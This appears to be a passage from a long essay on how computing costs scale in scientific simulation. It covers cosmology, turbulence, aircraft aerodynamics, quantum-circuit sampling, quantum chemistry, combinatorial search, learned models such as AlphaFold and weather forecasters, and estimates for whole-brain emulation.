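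Rounding the growth rate slightly causes far more error. *Numerical Cosmology* (2025) describes the number of particles as doubling every year. Starting from 400 in 1975, that would give 4.5 × 10^17 particles by 2025, about 100,000 times the actual record.

### The year 2348

Suto also used his formula to predict when a simulation would contain every dark-matter particle in a cube of the universe about 4.6 billion light years on each side. If each particle has a mass of one kiloelectronvolt, far less than an electron's, the cube contains about 10^83 of them. The formula gives a date of December 2348. Suto meant the prediction as a joke and said he had not checked the arithmetic, but it is correct.

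Suto is uncertain by a factor of 10^8 about how many particles he has to simulate, but a particle 100 million times lighter would move the date by only 37 years, to 2386, in a forecast that spans almost four centuries. This precision comes from the logarithm in the formula for linear costs and is not evidence of whether the simulation is possible.

Memory limits alone rule out the forecast. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even a computer made from all of them would have to store the data for about a thousand dark-matter particles in each atom. The forecast also requires 234 more doublings of the number of particles, but there were only 33 between 1975 and 2025. The predicted date is uncertain too, because it depends on the period used to measure growth. The average rate since 2003 moves the date to the early 2400s, and the rate since 2016 moves it to around the year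 4000.

### Why turbulence costs the cube of the Reynolds number

In a turbulent flow, large eddies break up into smaller ones until viscosity, the friction within the fluid, smooths them out. The size of the smallest eddies depends on the Reynolds number, Re, which is the speed of the flow times its size, divided by the viscosity. For an airliner's wing, Re is in the tens of millions. Direct numerical simulation calculates every eddy, down to the smallest, and we can work out how much computation this takes with a short argument.

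Let U be the speed of the largest eddies and L their size, and let u and l be the speed and size of the smallest. Write ν for the viscosity. Large eddies pass their energy on at a rate of about U³/L for each kilogram of fluid. In a steady flow, the energy moves down through the smaller eddies at the same rate, so u³/l is also about U³/L. Viscosity takes over when the Reynolds number of the eddy itself, ul/ν, falls to about 1, which means that u is about ν/l. Substituting this into the energy balance gives:

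(L/l)⁴ ≈ (UL/ν)³ = Re³, so L/l ≈ Re^(3/4)

The grid cells must be about as small as the smallest eddies, so the grid has about Re^(3/4) cells along each edge, or Re^(9/4) in total, where Re is the Reynolds number. The fluid must not cross more than about one cell per time step, so following it across the whole region takes about Re^(3/4) steps. Multiplying cells by steps shows that the total computation grows as Re³. Doubling the Reynolds number therefore takes eight times as much computation, and if computing power doubles every two years, the reachable Reynolds number doubles every six.

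The computation needed by the same program grows with the fourth power of the number of cells along an edge, as in a weather model refined in every direction. Steven Orszag and G. S. Patterson published the first direct simulations of three-dimensional turbulence in 1972, with 32 cells along each edge of a cube. *GPU-enabled extreme-scale turbulence simulations* (2025), by P. K. Yeung and colleagues, describes runs on the Frontier supercomputer with 32,768 cells along each edge. This 1,024-fold increase takes 2^40 times as much computation and raises the reachable Reynolds number about 10,000-fold.

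A forecaster who used the fourth-power law and a doubling time of two years would have expected only about 3,200 cells along an edge by 2025. The error probably comes from the doubling time, since the growth law follows from the way the program works. Forty doublings of computing power in 53 years means one every 1.3 years. The record runs used ever larger and more expensive machines, so the computing power available to them grew faster than Moore's law.

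### Forecasts for aircraft

Simulating a whole aircraft is harder than simulating turbulence in a cube, because very thin layers of turbulent air form along the aircraft's surface. In *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations* (2000), Philippe Spalart of Boeing estimated when computers would be fast enough for this. Besides direct simulation, he considered large-eddy simulation, which calculates the larger eddies and approximates the effects of the smaller ones with formulas. He started from a hybrid method that needed less computing power and that he expected to be practical in 2000.

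| Method | Grid points | Time steps | Points × steps | Spalart's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid method | 10^8 | 10^4 | 10^12 | 2000 |
| Large-eddy simulation | 10^11.5 | 10^6.7 | 10^18.2 | 2045 |
| Direct simulation | 10^16 | 10^7.7 | 10^23.7 | 2080 |

Spalart assumed that computing power would grow fivefold every five years, or double about every 2.2 years. Large-eddy simulation needs 10^6.2 times as much work as the hybrid method, or nearly 21 doublings, so the formula gives a date of 2044. Direct simulation needs about 39 doublings, which gives 2084. Both dates are close to Spalart's own.

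The choice of trend affects the forecast dates more than any rounding does. At the 1.3-year doubling time of the turbulence records, large-eddy simulation would become possible in about 2027 and direct simulation in the early 2050s. But those records reflect growth in grid size, and an aircraft simulation also needs many more time steps, which must run in order and so can't be divided among extra processors. Even at one step per second, the 50 million steps of Spalart's direct simulation would take 19 months.

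In 2025, Yeung's grid of 35 trillion points is already about 100 times larger than the one Spalart said large-eddy simulation would need, and about 280 times smaller than the one for direct simulation. But on Spalart's schedule, computing power should have grown about 4,300-fold by 2026, which would still be nearly 400 times too little for large-eddy simulation. The date he forecast for it is therefore still untested.

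Engineers have meanwhile found a method that needs less computing power. In *Large eddy simulation of aircraft at affordable cost* (2021), Konrad Goc and colleagues used formulas for the air next to the surface, which let them simulate complete aircraft with a small fraction of Spalart's grid points. Whether this beats the 2045 forecast depends on how much detail the user needs. A coarse grid can be good enough for calculating forces such as lift, so the simulation whose computing needs Spalart estimated may never be necessary.

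Dean Chapman of NASA had made the opposite mistake in *Computational Aerodynamics Development and Outlook* (1979), expecting large-eddy simulation to become practical for aircraft much sooner than it did. This was partly because he estimated that the grid for the flow outside the thinnest layer at the surface would grow only as Re^0.4, where Re is the Reynolds number. Haecheon Choi and Parviz Moin redid the calculation in *Grid-point requirements for large eddy simulation* (2012) and found growth proportional to Re. If the Reynolds number rises 100-fold, Chapman's law requires about six times as many points, and the corrected law requires 100 times as many. The difference amounts to about four doublings of computing power, before counting any extra time steps.

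### Predicted and actual progress

The table lists the forecasts of size and the number of doublings in computing power or memory that would explain each miss. The first, second and fourth rows assume a doubling time of two years. The qubit forecast came closest partly because the cost of simulation grows exponentially with the number of qubits, so two unexpected doublings added only two qubits. The same two doublings would have quadrupled the number of particles in a simulation with linear cost.

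| Record | Growth law | Predicted | Actual | Miss in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits at full precision, 2006 to 2025 | exponential | 45 | 47 | 2 too few |
| Particles in star clusters, 1963 to 2011 | quadratic | about 400,000 | over 1 million | about 2.6 too few |
| Particles in cosmology, 2025 (Suto's fit) | nearly linear | 22 trillion | 4.2 trillion | about 2.4 too many |
| Turbulence cells along an edge, 1972 to 2025 | fourth power | about 3,200 | 32,768 | about 13.5 too few |
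| Large-eddy simulation of an aircraft | steep polynomial | 2045 (Spalart) | coarse versions by 2021 | not yet testable |
| Direct simulation of an aircraft | about Re³ | 2080 (Spalart) | largest grid about 280 times too small | not yet testable |

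## When an exponential cost can be avoided

The Jülich program needs twice the memory for each added qubit because it stores every amplitude, whatever circuit it is running. Another method may need far less memory for the same circuit. People who call a problem exponential may mean only that the best method known takes exponential time, or they may mean that every possible method must take exponential time on some inputs. A forecaster can't work out from either claim how much computing a particular case will need.

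Computer scientists usually prove hardness for the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, probably no method can solve it quickly for every input. But a method may still be fast on nearly all inputs that arise in practice, and an approximate answer may be much easier to find than an exact one.

Scientists have avoided some exponential increases in computing time and memory by storing quantum states more compactly, accepting approximate answers, ruling out most of the possibilities in a search without examining them, and training programs on known answers. These methods often help more than decades of faster hardware would have, but each fails on some cases.

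### Quantum states with little entanglement

Qubits are entangled when describing each one separately does not fully describe the whole. Without entanglement, two numbers per qubit are enough, so n qubits take 2n numbers instead of 2^n. A tensor network handles limited entanglement by storing a small table of numbers, called a tensor, for each qubit and linking it to the tables of neighbouring qubits. The size of each link, its bond dimension D, limits how much entanglement the network can represent.

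For qubits in a row, each table holds about 2D² numbers. A hundred qubits with D = 100 need about two million numbers, compared with 10^30 amplitudes. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantum Advantage* that the work grows as D³ for a row and as fast as D^13 for a square grid. Doubling D multiplies the work by 8 for a row and by up to 8,192 for a grid, so programs for grids usually make further approximations.

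The cost still grows exponentially, but with the entanglement instead of the number of qubits. If the two halves of the row share E bits of entanglement, D must be at least 2^E. In the lowest-energy states of many one-dimensional materials, E hardly changes as the row gets longer, so the cost grows only linearly with its length. Each round of gates in a quantum circuit can add entanglement, so the cost can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, until E reaches its maximum of n/2 and the method no longer saves anything. De Raedt and colleagues note that a tensor-network program has handled some shallow circuits with up to 100 qubits, compared with 50 in their own simulation, but that such methods lose their advantage on arbitrary circuits.

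### Google's 10,000 years

In 2019, Google's Sycamore processor applied 20 rounds of randomly chosen gates to 53 qubits, then measured the qubits to get a string of 53 zeros and ones. It produced a million such strings in 200 seconds. Google estimated that Summit, then the fastest supercomputer, would need 10,000 years to do the same.

The processor was so noisy that it scored only about 0.002 on a scale where a perfect machine scores 1 and random coin flips score 0. A classical program only had to match that score. *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* (2021) also pointed out that Google's estimate relied on one particular algorithm and was not a theoretical limit for all algorithms.

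Other researchers soon brought the time down. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, mention IBM's early rival estimate of about two and a half days. *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020) estimated under 20 days from timings of parts of the calculation on Alibaba's computers. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) describes a later run on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer. Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, then beat the processor's time with 1,432 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once.

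| Year | Machine | Output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Summit (Google's estimate) | 1 million samples | 10,000 years |
| 2019 | Summit (IBM's estimate) | every amplitude | about 2.5 days |
| 2020 | Summit-class machine (Alibaba's estimate) | 1 million samples | under 20 days |
| 2021 | Sunway, 41.9 million cores | 1 million correlated samples | 304 seconds |
| 2021 | 512 GPUs | 1 million samples | 15 hours |
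| 2024 | 1,432 GPUs | 3 million samples | 86 seconds |

Unlike the samples from the quantum processor, Sycamore, the Sunway samples were not independent of one another, so the Sunway run did not fully reproduce the experiment. Sycamore took 600 seconds to produce three million samples, about seven times as long as the GPUs took in 2024.

Zhao and colleagues treated the whole circuit as a tensor network, with a small table for each gate. To find the probability of an output string, a program multiplies the tables together and sums over the links between them. The order of these steps greatly affects the amount of work. The team fixed the values on some links, which split the calculation into about 17 million independent pieces that add up to the exact answer. Each piece contributes about equally to the accuracy, and the target score was very low, so the team calculated only about 5,000 of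 them, or 0.03 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues saved more work by generating 1,024 candidate strings for every sample they needed and keeping the most probable ones. This multiplies the score by about seven, the natural logarithm of 1,024, without making the underlying simulation any more accurate. They measured the simulation's fidelity, or closeness to the ideal quantum state, at under 0.02 per cent, about a tenth of the experiment's. They therefore matched Google's score but not its fidelity. Matching the fidelity too would take roughly ten times as many pieces, which could still be done in minutes.

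The time per sample fell from Google's estimate by a factor of about 10^10, or 33 doublings of speed, in under five years. Faster hardware explains very little of this, since Summit had more than 27,000 GPUs of an older type. A forecaster who took the 10,000 years as fixed and expected computing power to double every two years would not have predicted this speed until about 2085.

### Random circuits that remain hard

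The new methods made the 2019 circuit easy to simulate, but the computing time still rises steeply for larger circuits. In *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2024) estimated how long the supercomputer Frontier would need to simulate several experiments using a modern tensor-network method. The estimate is 1.6 seconds for Google's 2019 circuit and 6.4 billion years for their own, which has 83 qubits and 32 cycles. Adding 30 qubits and 12 cycles therefore doubles the time about 57 times, which is more times than better methods had halved it for the 2019 circuit.

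The number of cycles matters as much as the number of qubits. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long Frontier would take to draw a million samples from 61-qubit circuits of different lengths.

| Cycles | Estimated time on Frontier |
|---|---|
| 20 | 44 seconds |
| 24 | 2.2 hours |
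| 28 | 7 days |
| 32 | 2 years |
| 36 | 110 years |
| 40 | 100 years |

Up to about 32 cycles, every four extra cycles multiply the computation needed for one amplitude by roughly 300. Beyond 36 the growth nearly stops, because the largest table in the calculation already has about as many entries as the full list of amplitudes. The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of cycles in short circuits and on the number of qubits in long ones. The estimate falls slightly at 40 cycles because the processor's output is noisier there, so a less accurate classical simulation is enough to match it.

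IBM's processor produced a million samples from the 36-cycle circuit in 19 seconds. Sedrakyan and colleagues, most of whom work for the quantum software company BlueQubit, stress that 110 years is an estimate for one algorithm, not a lower bound. They also assumed unlimited memory, which favours the classical computer.

In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026) argues that it has, because classical programs have matched only the first of the large random-circuit experiments. It seems they could also match a 56-qubit Chinese experiment from 2021, but they cannot match later ones, which include 98-qubit runs on the machine that *Helios* (2025) describes. Fewer than half of the people he informally polled in the field agreed with him, and he suspects that many had dismissed the idea after the 2019 claim was overturned. He concedes that the evidence is indirect. Nobody can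 calculate the ideal probabilities for the hardest circuits, so researchers infer the score from smaller or simplified ones.

IBM and the University of Chicago tried to avoid this difficulty in 2026. They started with Clifford gates, which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently, so they could measure how accurately the processor ran the circuit. They then added T gates, which make simulation harder, but only where they would not disturb the built-in error checks. In July they announced that the processor had achieved a quantum advantage in a run of about 15 minutes.

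Classical programs soon caught up. The first circuit had its qubits in a line, which made the probabilities of its outputs easy to calculate, so the experimenters arranged the next circuit's qubits in a ring. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026) notes that the experiment's two-qubit gates also help tensor networks. They are all CZ gates, which add only half as much to the entanglement across a cut as the gates Google used.

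Qiu and colleagues then used eight GPUs to reproduce the 64-qubit ring circuit and an earlier 70-qubit circuit without T gates. For the ring circuit, they drew 1,389 samples in 864 seconds, compared with 870 seconds for the processor. Their samples had a fidelity of at least 0.908, while the experimenters could guarantee only 0.349 for the processor. For the 70-qubit circuit, the experimenters had estimated that a classical simulation would take up to 10^25 seconds, or about 300 million billion years. The GPUs produced 1,726 samples in 21 minutes, while the processor took about 32 minutes to produce the same number.

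The 70-qubit circuit was easy to sample because it was so strongly entangled. The entanglement makes half of the output bits coin flips, and the other half follow from a table of 2^35 amplitudes, which takes 256 gigabytes. The cost is still exponential but grows as 2^(n/2), so each doubling of memory adds two qubits instead of one. The method needs 8 terabytes for 80 qubits and 256 terabytes for 90, and Qiu and colleagues expect it to become impractical somewhere between 80 and 90 qubits.

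The ring circuit was easy to simulate for a different reason. Its error checks left so little room for T gates that only one of the 314 came in the first 50 of its 73 rounds, and T gates near the end add little to the work of simulating a circuit on a classical computer. Exame's *Como a IBM checou o resultado de um cálculo quântico* (2026) reported at the end of November that the comparison between quantum and classical computers was still unsettled.

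Researchers using classical computers have also exploited the arrangement of qubits in simulations of magnetic materials. *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025) applied belief propagation, in which each tensor passes a short summary to its neighbours, to systems that the company D-Wave had run on its quantum machine. The method gives exact results if the links between tensors form a tree, and good results if correlations spread almost as they would on a tree. D-Wave's comment on the paper (2025) called the work a significant advance and acknowledged that its errors were sometimes lower than the quantum machine's, but pointed out that D-Wave had simulated a wide range of problems.

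### Kohn's exponential wall

Chemists faced exponential growth in computation long before anyone built a quantum computer. In his Nobel lecture, the physicist Walter Kohn described an "exponential wall" in calculations for molecules. The electrons' wave function, which contains all their amplitudes, depends on three coordinates per electron. If a program allows only three values for each coordinate, N electrons take 3^(3N) numbers. A computer with room for a billion numbers can then handle at most six electrons, and a hundred electrons would take about 10^143 numbers.

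Kohn had helped to find a way to avoid this exponential growth in computing time. In 1964, he and Pierre Hohenberg proved that the density of electrons in a molecule's lowest-energy state is enough to determine its energy. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. A year later, Kohn and Lu Sham showed how to calculate the density using imaginary electrons that do not interact with one another. This work is the basis of density functional theory, in which the computing time for a standard calculation grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons.

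The difficulty now lies in the formula that gives the energy for a given density. Kohn and Hohenberg proved that an exact formula exists, but nobody knows it. In 2009, Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that a program able to evaluate the exact formula efficiently for every system could solve problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. Chemists therefore use approximate formulas, which work well for many molecules but can fail when a molecule contains several metal atoms with unpaired electrons.

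A well-known example is the iron-molybdenum cofactor, the part of the enzyme nitrogenase where bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. It contains seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom. Different approximate formulas give different answers about which arrangement of its electrons has the lowest energy. Quantum computing researchers adopted a simplified model of the cofactor, with 113 electrons, as a standard benchmark. The model would occupy 152 qubits, and an exact description of it takes about 10^35 numbers.

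In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the model's lowest energy on ordinary computers. They found that the model has very many electronic states, each of them fairly simple. They began with 78,750 possible arrangements of spins and charges, used quick calculations to discard most of them, and applied more accurate methods to the few that remained. One of these methods uses a tensor network. Another starts from a single simple arrangement and adds corrections in which two, three or four electrons move together.

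The two methods lose accuracy for different reasons, so their agreement is good evidence for the result. The most cautious estimate has an uncertainty of about 1.25 kilocalories per mole, close to the 1 kilocalorie per mole that chemists call chemical accuracy. But Zhai and colleagues had to extrapolate to the final figure, using a curve that no theory guarantees. Their largest tensor-network calculation was still almost 9 kilocalories per mole above that figure. The model also leaves out the movements of the surrounding protein and many of the orbitals that the electrons can occupy.

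The tensor-network part would take an estimated 46 seconds on Frontier if the program used the whole machine perfectly. A version accurate enough to need no extrapolation would take about 23 hours. A recent estimate for a future quantum computer is 8.6 hours. All three figures exclude practical overheads, but there is no sign in them of an exponential gap between classical and quantum computers at this size.

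Chemists disagree about whether a gap would appear for larger molecules. Seunghoon Lee, Garnet Chan and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence for exponential quantum advantage in ground-state quantum chemistry* (2023), found no convincing evidence that one exists across chemistry in general. The usual quantum method must start from a state that resembles the answer, and its chance of success falls as the resemblance weakens. If the resemblance shrinks exponentially as molecules grow, the quantum computer also takes exponential time. If a good starting state is easy to find, the molecule may be simple enough for classical methods. Zhai, Chan and colleagues found a simple starting state for the cofactor whose overlap with the answer is about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would help a quantum computer too.

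Defenders of quantum computing can reply that chemists have tested their methods mainly on molecules where those methods work. The case for quantum computers is also stronger for questions about how electrons move over time, because entanglement tends to build up as they move. The cofactor result meets the benchmark but doesn't settle the dispute, because a result for one molecule of one size can't show how the required computation grows with size.

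### Searching without trying everything

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a given set of cities. With 49 cities, there are about 6 × 10^60 possible round trips. In 1954, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson nevertheless found one through 49 American cities and proved that no other was shorter, doing most of the work by hand.

They first relaxed the rules so that a road could count as, say, half used. This turns the search into a linear problem, which is much easier to solve. Its answer can't be longer than the shortest real tour, so it sets a lower limit on that tour's length. They then added conditions that every real tour satisfies but the relaxed answer violates, and solved the problem again. Each condition raises the limit. When the limit reaches the length of a tour they already have, that tour must be the shortest. Modern programs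 add these conditions automatically and split the problem into cases when they can't find more useful ones.

In 2006, David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues used such a program to solve a problem whose 85,900 cities were points on a computer chip. This took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. The method with the best proven limit on its running time in every case dates from 1962 and takes about n² × 2^n steps for n cities. Even if we ignore the n², a forecaster in 1954 who expected the number of steps to grow as 2^n and computing power to double every two years would have predicted a record of 75 cities for 2006.

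A slightly longer tour is often good enough, and accepting one makes it possible to tackle much larger problems. For a set of 1.9 million places around the world, researchers have found a tour that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest one.

The same leading program is still very slow on some sets of points, which Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong constructed. One set of only 200 points took it several days, over a million times as long as an ordinary problem of that size. A forecaster who knows only the number of cities therefore can't tell whether a problem will take less than a second or several days.

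Programs for Boolean satisfiability, known as SAT solvers, have improved in a similar way. A modern solver guesses values for some variables and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds which guesses caused it and records a rule against repeating that combination. If three guesses caused the contradiction in a problem with 100 variables, the new rule excludes an eighth of the 2^100 possible assignments.

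Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared this progress with progress in hardware. They ran old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver of each period solved.

| Computer | Old solvers (1996–2003) | New solvers (2016–2019) |
|---|---|---|
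| 1999 | 73 | 106 |
| 2019 | 93 | 195 |

A new solver on the old computer solved slightly more problems than an old solver on the new one. New hardware alone added 20 solved problems and new software alone added 33, but the two together added 122. One likely reason is that recent solvers are written for modern processors and for far more memory than the old machine had. Fichte and colleagues warn that the result might differ for other problems or solvers.

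Some satisfiability problems still take these solvers exponential time. One is deciding whether n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no more than one in each. The answer is obviously no, but in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the basic kind of reasoning solvers use needs exponentially many steps to show this. Better hardware will never make a solver of this kind practical for large numbers of pigeons, though a solver that can count will answer almost immediately.

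### Learning the answer from examples

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1969, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids could take about 10^300 shapes. Real proteins often fold within seconds, so they cannot try every shape in turn.

A chain of 100 links, each with three possible positions, shows how proteins might avoid an exponential search. Trying every combination takes up to 3^100 attempts, or about 5 × 10^47. If each link could find its right position independently, 300 attempts would be enough. The links of a real protein do affect one another, but the forces between them favour many partly correct shapes, which guides the chain towards the final one.

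In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in several simplified models, including one that represents amino acids as two kinds of beads on a grid. These proofs are compatible with fast folding in nature because they concern the difficulty of solving the problem for every possible sequence. Cells mostly contain sequences that fold reliably, since evolution has removed many of those that don't.

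DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known protein structures and from patterns in related proteins. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error in the position of the main chain was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was almost three times as large. On one GPU, a prediction took about 36 seconds for 256 amino acids and 2.1 hours for 2,500. Between these two lengths, the time grew roughly as the length to the power 2.3. If it had grown as 2^n, where n is the number of amino acids, the longer prediction would have taken about 10^675 times as long as the shorter one.

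AlphaFold avoids an exponential search by predicting a protein's final structure without simulating how it folds. A researcher who wants to know how long a protein takes to fold, or how it sometimes misfolds, still needs a simulation that advances in tiny time steps. AlphaFold's predictions are also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives and for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape.

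Learned models can also replace simulations whose computation grows polynomially with size, such as weather forecasts. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on one chip, after four weeks of training on 32 chips. ECMWF added its own learned model, AIFS, to its regular service in February 2025. ECMWF reports that AIFS is up to 20 per cent more accurate than its physical model on some measures and uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast. That saving is equivalent to about ten doublings in hardware efficiency, which would take 20 years at one doubling every two years.

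The American weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025. One of its learned models needs 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of the corresponding physical model. It predicts the paths of tropical storms better at longer range, but its first version predicted their strength less well.

These savings depend on the physical models. ECMWF trained AIFS on decades of past weather, which it had reconstructed by combining observations with a physical simulation. Each forecast still starts from an estimate of the current weather made in a similar way. Part of the saving also comes from lower resolution, since AIFS has a grid spacing of about 28 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physical model.

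Learned models can also be inaccurate in conditions absent from their training data. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several of them with ECMWF's physical model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physical model was more accurate, and the learned ones tended to underestimate how extreme the records were. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that the learned model Pangu-Weather failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Someone who used Pangu-Weather to study Lorenz's limit would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

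### Avoidable and stubborn exponentials

A forecaster should first identify the quantity in the exponent. For a tensor network, this is the entanglement, which may stay small as the number of particles grows. If it hardly changes across several measured system sizes, simulating much larger systems can remain feasible. If it grows in step with the number of parts, as it does in deep random circuits, the tensor network only delays the exponential growth until the system is larger.

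Whether an exponential cost can be avoided also depends on where the problem comes from. Maps, chip layouts and proteins have regularities that a program can use, even if nobody has identified them all. Physicists chose random circuits because they have as little structure as possible, and Hougardy and Zhong designed their points to defeat a particular method. But people who try to make a problem hard can still leave structure that a program can exploit, as happened with IBM's circuits because they had to leave room for error checks.

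Whether exponential computation can be avoided can also depend on how accurate the answer must be. A route within 0.05 per cent of the shortest is good enough for a delivery company, while a mathematician may need a proof that no shorter one exists. The forecaster needs to check that an answer that takes less computation still serves the original purpose. A predicted protein structure can help a chemist design a drug, but it can't replace a simulation of how the protein folds.

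Some methods divide the cost by a constant, while others change the exponent. If the cost grows as 2^n, the 33 doublings saved in the Sycamore case add only 33 parts to the reachable size, whereas the 70-qubit method doubles the number of parts added by every later doubling of hardware. A speed-up measured at only one size can't show which kind of method produced it.

Many failed attempts to find a faster simulation method are evidence that a system is hard to simulate faster, though weaker evidence than a proof. Researchers have worked hard on simulating random circuits since 2019, and Hangleiter would regard any major progress now as a breakthrough. By contrast, other groups overturned the estimates of how hard IBM's circuits were to simulate classically soon after those estimates were made. An estimate that only the experimenters have checked deserves little confidence, particularly if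 a high estimate supports their claim.

An undiscovered shortcut can only make a calculation possible sooner, so a forecast based on the best-known method gives the latest date, provided that the hardware trend continues and the growth law is right. Someone worried that the calculation will become possible early, such as a government whose secrets depend on its difficulty, should allow for a shortcut, but someone whose plan needs the calculation should not count on one.

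Suppose a simulation needs 100 more doublings of computing power, which would take 200 years at one doubling every two years. If researchers have a 10 per cent chance of finding a good shortcut in each decade, they have about a 41 per cent chance of finding one within 50 years. The 10 per cent figure is invented, and past successes are a poor guide to the real one because people remember the problems where a shortcut was found and forget many where none was. Still, giving the dates with and without a shortcut, along with their probabilities, is more honest than averaging them, because the average would fall in a period when neither outcome is likely.

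## Brain emulation worked through

The LessWrong doubter and optimist argued about how the computation needed to simulate a brain grows with the number of neurons. For a human brain, that number is fixed at about 86 billion. To forecast when emulation will arrive, we also need the amount of computation per neuron, a completed simulation, and a hardware trend.

### How much computation a brain takes

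In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time at several levels of detail. A spiking model describes each neuron with a few numbers and makes it send a pulse, or spike, when its voltage crosses a threshold. A more detailed model divides the neuron's branches into short compartments and calculates the currents through ion channels, the pores in the cell's membrane. A still more detailed model could track the proteins in each compartment, or even every molecule.

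The table compares the roadmap's estimates with the 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second of the supercomputer LineShine and assumes one doubling every two years.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Doublings beyond LineShine | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | none | none |
| Branched neurons with ion channels | 10^22 | 12 | 24 years |
| Amounts of each protein | 10^26 | 25 | 51 years |
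| Locations and states of protein complexes | 10^30 | 39 | 77 years |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 82 | 164 years |

All five rows describe the same brain, but the computation required varies by 25 powers of ten, and so does the electricity. At the record efficiency of the supercomputer KAIROS, the spiking model would draw about 14 megawatts. The model with ion channels would draw 140 gigawatts, or 4 per cent of the world's electricity output, and the protein model would draw about 400 times the world's output.

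Nobody yet knows which row is right. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) still quote the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, which leaves out the single-molecule level. They expect the range to stay that wide until researchers agree on how much detail an emulation needs.

At any one level of detail, the computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of synapses, the connections between neurons. Suppose the brain has 100 trillion synapses and a program updates each one every 0.1 milliseconds, using ten operations. That takes 10^14 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^19 operations a second. The program could instead update each synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire about once a second, which is typical of a resting human cortex, the synapses need 10^15 operations a second, and updating the neurons themselves every 0.1 milliseconds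 adds about 10^16. The total is about 1,000 times smaller than with the first method, but with either method, doubling the number of neurons doubles the computation if the number of synapses per neuron stays the same.

The evidence doesn't suggest that neurons in larger brains have more synapses each. If they did, the cost would grow faster than linearly. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a comparison of brain tissue in which primate neurons received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons. Estimates of the total number of synapses in the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, but a tenfold error moves the forecast date by less than seven years.

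### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, though only with simple models of each neuron.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | spiking | 578 times slower than life |
| Digital Twin Brain, 14,012 GPUs (2023) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | spiking | 65 to 119 times slower |
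| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | branched, hundreds of compartments | 32 times slower |
| CerebroSim, LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | spiking | not stated in the paper's abstract |

The newest and largest simulation comes from Sun Yat-sen University in China. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a weak-scaling efficiency of 91 per cent. Weak scaling means enlarging the model and the machine together, so that each processor keeps the same amount of work. At 91 per cent efficiency, the largest run takes only about 10 per cent longer than the small baseline run. Total processor time therefore grows almost in proportion to the model's size, even including the time spent passing spikes between processors, which a count of synapses leaves out.

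That communication still takes a lot of time. The simulation sustained 24 petaflop/s on nodes with a combined peak of about 2,200 petaflop/s, so it used roughly 1 per cent of their arithmetic capacity. The average message carrying spikes is 357 bytes long, but the network is efficient only with messages of several kilobytes, so Feng and colleagues bundle messages travelling in the same direction. They also make use of the delay in real nerve fibres. A signal takes 76 time steps on average to reach its target, so the program can often send it before it is due.

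CerebroSim saves memory by recalculating connections when it needs them instead of storing them all. It can do this because it generates the connections by rule, guided by brain scans that show only the large-scale wiring. A particular person's connections follow no known formula, so an emulation of that person would have to store them.

*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the JUPITER supercomputer could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex. The largest network the team ran had about 230 million neurons, on 1,024 GPUs. For larger networks, it had a few processors build their share of the connections without simulating any activity. Futurism reported the estimate as something the team had demonstrated.

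The mouse-cortex simulation has far fewer neurons but models each one in much more detail. Researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions ran it on Fugaku, which took up to 32 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity. According to the website of the simulation software, Neulite, the team used a "perisomatic" model. Such models put the active ion channels in and around the cell body and treat most of the branches as passive cables.

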